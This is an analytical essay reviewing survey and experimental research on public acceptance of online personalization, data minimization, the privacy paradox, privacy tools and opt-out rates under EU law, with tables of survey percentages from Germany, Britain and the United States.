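In *Can I have it non-personalised?*, Leszczynska and Baltag (2024) criticize earlier research, including the Max Planck survey, for comparing kinds of personalization that differ in usefulness. People may prefer film recommendations to advertisements simply because they would rather hear about films. To remove this difference, Leszczynska and Baltag ran three experiments in late 2022 with 3,436 participants, each of whom read an offer for an invented music, shopping or news app.

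Every version of the app asked for the user's browser history, date of birth and email address. Half the versions used this data to personalize the app itself, for example by suggesting new artists and songs to suit the user's taste. The others used it to display third-party advertisements for such artists and songs. The app was either free or cost €9.99 a month. Participants rated their willingness to share the data from 1 (extremely unwilling) to 7 (extremely willing).

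| App | Personalized service | Personalized advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 3.68 | 3.59 |
| Shopping | 3.44 | 3.26 |
| News | 3.23 | 3.14 |

The average ratings were slightly higher for services in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant, even for all participants together (p = 0.07). Among the six combinations of app and price, the difference was significant only for the paid shopping app (p = 0.045). With six tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. If there is a real difference, it is around 2% of the scale. Price mattered more, as participants were less willing to share data with the paid music and news apps than with the free ones, by 0.5 and 0.7 points, apparently because they resented having to give data as well as money.

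These experiments do not refute the acceptability gap. Both groups rated their willingness to share data, so Leszczynska and Baltag compared two purposes for data collection, rather than acceptance of a service with acceptance of the data collection behind it. They also asked participants whether they would use the app. Comparing those answers with willingness to share would come closer to testing the gap, but their hypotheses concerned only sharing.

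The typical answer in the experiments was 3, "slightly unwilling", even though every offer named both a purpose and a benefit. Since a promise of better music did not make most people willing, the lack of a promised benefit is probably not the only reason the data question in the Max Planck survey scored badly. In 2019, by contrast, 77% of Germans and 84% of Britons accepted the collection of unspecified data for film or music recommendations. Naming the data may therefore be part of what puts people off, whatever the purpose.

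That comparison is loose. Finding a practice acceptable in general is easier than agreeing to hand over one's own browser history, and that is a lot to give a music app. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay, 79% were under 45, and their choices were hypothetical. Some may also have missed the difference between a suggested song and an advertised one, since the descriptions differed by only a few words. Leszczynska and Baltag reply that participants noticed the equally brief mention of price and expected the news app to be more intrusive when it personalized advertisements.

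Leszczynska and Baltag were interested in the question because of its legal implications. Under EU data protection law, a company can often personalize a service without asking for separate consent, because the personalization is part of its contract with the customer. In 2022, however, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, rejected Meta's argument that personalized advertising was necessary to fulfil its contract with users. Leszczynska and Baltag argue that people do not draw this distinction between services and advertising, and that companies should need explicit consent to personalize either. They also want customers to be able to choose a version of the service that isn't personalized. The finding of general reluctance supports giving people that choice, but it is weaker evidence of how many would take it, because participants never had to compare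 a personalized app with a plain one.

### Collecting less data

Kozyreva and colleagues instead conclude from the gap that platforms should personalize their services using less personal data. They appeal to data minimization, a principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that limits organizations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. If people like the services but dislike the data collection, a service that works as well with less data would suit them better.

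Kozyreva and colleagues write that platforms can collect less data "without loss of quality in the recommendations". They cite Biega, Potash and colleagues' *Operationalizing the legal principle of data minimization for personalization* (2020) and a 2018 paper by Wen and colleagues on letting users filter their own data. Biega and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the loss of quality might not be substantial but could affect some users more than others, which a platform would miss if it checked only the average quality of its recommendations.

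Sites that want to collect less data could start with message content and contacts, which were the least acceptable kinds of data in every country. A film or shopping site could probably manage without either. Viewing and purchase records would be much harder for such sites to give up, and fewer people object to them.

However, collecting only the more acceptable data would not keep the less acceptable information private. Kozyreva and colleagues note that algorithms can infer political views, personality and sexual orientation from people's behaviour online. In each country, acceptance of recording likes and shares was at least 13 points higher than acceptance of using political views or sexual orientation in advertising. A platform could stop asking users about their political views and sexual orientation and still infer much of this information from their likes. Rules on collection would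 therefore need to come with rules on what companies may infer.

Individual choices are similarly limited because companies can use data from their users to predict facts about people who have never signed up, building what researchers call "shadow profiles". Someone who refuses to share anything may still be exposed by friends who share freely or whom a website's design has steered into sharing. For this reason, Kozyreva and colleagues argue that privacy is partly a public good and that protecting it cannot be left to each user's settings.

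## Privacy concern and what people do about it

About eight in ten respondents in each country said they were concerned about their data privacy online, but no more than 40% used any single privacy tool listed in the questionnaire. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between people's stated concern about privacy and how little they do to protect it the privacy paradox. The acceptability gap, by contrast, is a difference between two opinions.

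Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne about what people intend to disclose and what they actually disclose. Kokolakis (2017), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, also credits a 2001 study by Brown, who found that people would let online retailers track them for financial gain. In a later experiment in Germany, typical of the research, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One shop was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for year of birth and favourite colour. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop.

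### Concern and protection in the three countries

The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. Several figures come from a chart in the preprint by Kozyreva and colleagues.

| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern about data privacy** | | | |
| Very concerned | 35 | 33 | 44 |
| Somewhat concerned | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 82 | 81 | 82 |
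| **Tools and measures in current use** | | | |
| Ad blockers | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| Adjusting privacy and ad settings on platforms | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Incognito mode | 33 | 28 | 35 |
| Software against monitoring, such as a VPN | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Avoiding certain websites | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| Search engines that protect privacy | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| None of these | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| **Settings pages used in the past year** | | | |
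| Facebook privacy (Facebook users only) | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| Google privacy (Google account holders only) | 47 | 44 | 53 |
| Browser privacy | 47 | 42 | 48 |
| No settings page | 20 | 24 | 19 |

According to the article's text, 17% of Americans used no tool and 19% used no settings page. The preprint's chart reverses these two figures, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The discrepancy is larger for Facebook's privacy settings, which 45% of Germans had used according to the German report and 59% according to the article. The report's figure is a share of all respondents, while the article's is a share of those who had used Facebook in the past year, about 72% of the German sample. Since 59% of 72% is about 42%, the different base explains most of the gap. The remaining two or three points probably come from people who reported using the settings but not Facebook itself. The figure for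 browser settings, which needed no such filter, is 47% in both publications.

Kozyreva and colleagues write that respondents took "few steps" to protect their privacy, and they did use an average of only 1.6 to 1.8 of the six tools, depending on the country. But about eight in ten used at least one, roughly the same proportion as said they were concerned. In Germany, only 12% had used neither a tool nor a settings page. The 82% counted as concerned is also a generous figure, since it includes people who gave the milder answer, which was the more popular one in Germany and Britain. Among Germans, 35% were "very concerned" and 38% had an ad blocker. It is hard to say that people do too little without some idea of how much protection a given level of concern calls for.

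Using one of these tools is also an imperfect sign of concern. Many people install ad blockers because ads annoy them, and incognito mode is useful for hiding browsing history from others in the household. The settings question asked which pages respondents had used "to check and/or adjust" their data, so people who looked at a page without changing anything also counted. Small differences in wording mattered. While 45% of Germans had used Facebook's privacy page in the past year, only 37% ticked "adjusting privacy and ad settings on online platforms" as a measure they used. The German report cites the 37% to illustrate how little people do.

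All these figures are self-reported. Kokolakis recommends using evidence of actual behaviour instead, which would have been difficult to collect in a six-minute online survey. The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. Respondents rated their concern immediately before seeing the lists of settings and tools, and someone who had just claimed to be very concerned may have ticked an extra box to seem consistent.

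### How the researchers changed their interpretation

In the German report of February 2020, Kozyreva and colleagues wrote that high levels of concern "are not reflected in behavior". In the August preprint, they wrote that the results "did not reveal a mere inconsistency" and that concern and protection were moderately related. The 2021 article omits the remark about inconsistency but still reports the moderate relation.

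The same German data were now compared in a different way. The German report had compared the percentage of people who were concerned with the percentage who used each tool, which cannot show whether concerned people are the ones using the tools. Suppose that 82 out of 100 people are concerned and 38 use an ad blocker. Those totals would be the same whether about 31 of the 38 users were concerned, as expected if concern made no difference, or all 38 were.

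For the preprint and the article, Kozyreva and colleagues divided respondents into three groups by their concern about privacy: very concerned, somewhat concerned, and not very or not at all concerned. More concerned respondents were more likely to use privacy tools and change their settings. The chart shows each group's percentages as unlabelled points, and the article gives no correlation coefficient, so "moderately" is only a loose description of the relationship's strength.

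The later interpretation seems better, although the earlier one is still used. *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, a 2024 study discussed below, cites the 2021 article for the point that privacy concerns do not necessarily lead to protective behaviour.

### Evidence from other studies

Kozyreva and colleagues compare their result with a meta-analysis by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017), *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, which combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People with greater privacy concerns were more likely to take protective measures, and less likely to use online services and share information. Kozyreva and colleagues describe the link with protection as modest. However, concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which fits the paradox. This may be because people who want to keep in touch with friends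 have few alternatives to joining, but can still choose how much to post.

Such a link may arise because people differ in many ways at once. Someone who works with computers, for instance, may know more about data collection and also find a VPN easier to install. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, reduced this problem by questioning the same 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart. They could then compare each person's level of concern with other people's and with that person's own usual level.

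Both comparisons were evidence against the paradox. People who were more concerned than others shared slightly less personal information, and people also shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual. The second result is harder to explain by occupation or technical skill, since these rarely change much in six months. But Dienlin and colleagues found no effect of concern on sharing six months later, and they call for more research on cause and effect. News of a data leak, for example, could make people worry more and post less for a few weeks without any lasting change in their habits.

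In the most recent test, *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) surveyed 1,398 adult social media users in the United States. They asked about privacy from other people, such as friends and employers, and from institutions, such as the platforms themselves. More concerned users did more to manage both kinds of privacy. This link was stronger among people who were cynical about privacy, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to be weaker. The result is surprising because cynicism is a popular explanation for why worried people do nothing.

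Dienlin worked on both of these later studies, so they are not fully independent, and both rely on self-reports. Still, they agree with Baruh and colleagues' much larger body of evidence and with the Max Planck surveys. The claim that concern is unrelated to protection looks wrong, but all of this research is consistent with the weaker claim that many worried people do very little to protect themselves.

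### General worries and particular choices

Solove argues that even the weaker claim involves no paradox. People who say they value privacy are expressing a general attitude, but when they give a shop their address they are judging the risk of giving one piece of information to one recipient. A person can think privacy very important and also expect, correctly, that the shop will at most send a catalogue. Solove applies this to the DVD experiment, where European law limited what the shops could do with the data. The buyers may have seen little risk in revealing their income, in which case their doing so would not show how much they valued privacy.

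One of Solove's examples comes from research by Zeynep Tufekci on social media profiles. Many users openly listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but the odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, even after Tufekci controlled for privacy concerns. This was probably because women had more reason to fear unwanted calls.

If Solove is right, specific attitudes should predict behaviour better than general ones, and some evidence suggests that they do. In Palloks's account of the longitudinal study for the University of Vienna, Dienlin reports "strong correlations" when the researchers asked about concrete attitudes. The Max Planck survey included only one very general question about concern, so it may have understated how consistent people's behaviour is with their attitudes.

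If, as Solove argues, general concern is a poor guide to particular choices, then the 82% is of limited use in a debate about regulation because it cannot show which practices people want to stop. The ratings of individual services and kinds of data are more useful for that. Solove's argument is less convincing for protective tools than for disclosure, because an ad blocker works on many sites at once, so a general worry gives someone a reason to install one.

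Another explanation is that people cannot tell how large the risks are. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) tested this against the popular theory that immediate rewards tempt people to give up privacy. In an online experiment, 357 Americans chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher, if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, and a $5 voucher with no publication. They could also postpone the choice for a week, when an email would tell them more about the website.

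Cofone assigned participants to three groups. Postponing the choice reduced the value of either voucher by $1 in one group, choosing immediately did so in another, and neither did in the control group. People who know they give in to temptation should be willing to pay to commit early to the private voucher, while people who are unsure of the risk should be willing to pay to wait for information. Cofone found that participants valued waiting more than committing early, and concluded that uncertainty explains their choices better than temptation.

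However, the design was unlikely to reveal any effect of temptation, because all the vouchers arrived a week after the email and nobody was offered an immediate reward. The groups were also small, at about 120 people each, and a favourite drink is hardly sensitive information. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people want to know more before they give up data, but weaker evidence that temptation plays no part.

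### Simpler controls and training

Kozyreva and colleagues blame the online environment, which they argue does not give users simple ways to act on their concerns. They recommend privacy controls that are easier to find, understand and use. They also suggest "nudging", or arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick a particular option, and "boosting", or teaching people skills that help them make their own decisions.

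Some research supports this. Baruh and colleagues found that people who knew more about privacy used protective measures more. Solove cites research by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, who found that consumers quickly abandon privacy technology when it takes extra effort. But lack of skill is not the only obstacle. In a 2019 study of app downloads by Barth and colleagues, which Solove also cites, participants with technical backgrounds and a good understanding of the risks were still unwilling to pay for privacy.

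The Center for Adaptive Rationality tested a form of boosting in 2021. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues described two online experiments with 828 participants in total. Participants judged whether advertisements were aimed at people with their own personality, for example at extraverts or introverts. Some first completed a short questionnaire about the relevant personality trait, which improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. Reading a description of the trait instead did not help.

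That is a large improvement in recognizing targeted advertisements for a few minutes' work, but it doesn't stop companies from collecting the data behind them. People would also have to remember to ask themselves the question while scrolling through a real feed, where nobody prompts them.

Solove doubts that any amount of help for individuals will be enough. Thousands of organizations hold data about each person and combine it in ways that nobody can foresee, so even a perfectly rational user with excellent controls could not keep up. He would rather have the law regulate how organizations use, store and pass on data. This is a serious objection to relying on settings and training, but not to the rest of Kozyreva and colleagues' proposals, which include having platforms collect less data.

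### How many people would opt out

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of their recommendations that does not use personal profiles. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they would choose such a version. About 20% said they would. People's intention to opt out was associated with their privacy concerns, their attitudes to personalized recommendations and their awareness of them. Germans were particularly inclined to opt out, which fits their low acceptance of personalization in 2019.

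The 20% is far below the 57% of Germans and 51% of Britons who objected to personalized social media feeds in the Max Planck survey. The comparison is rough, because the later survey included other countries and asked what people would do rather than what they found acceptable. Some people may disapprove of personalized feeds in general but find their own useful. Others may expect an unpersonalized feed to be worse, and few had much experience with one.

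The share of people who opt out in practice may be below 20%, because stating an intention in a survey takes no effort. A platform can comply with the Act by leaving personalization on until the user turns it off, and people often leave such settings alone. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out.
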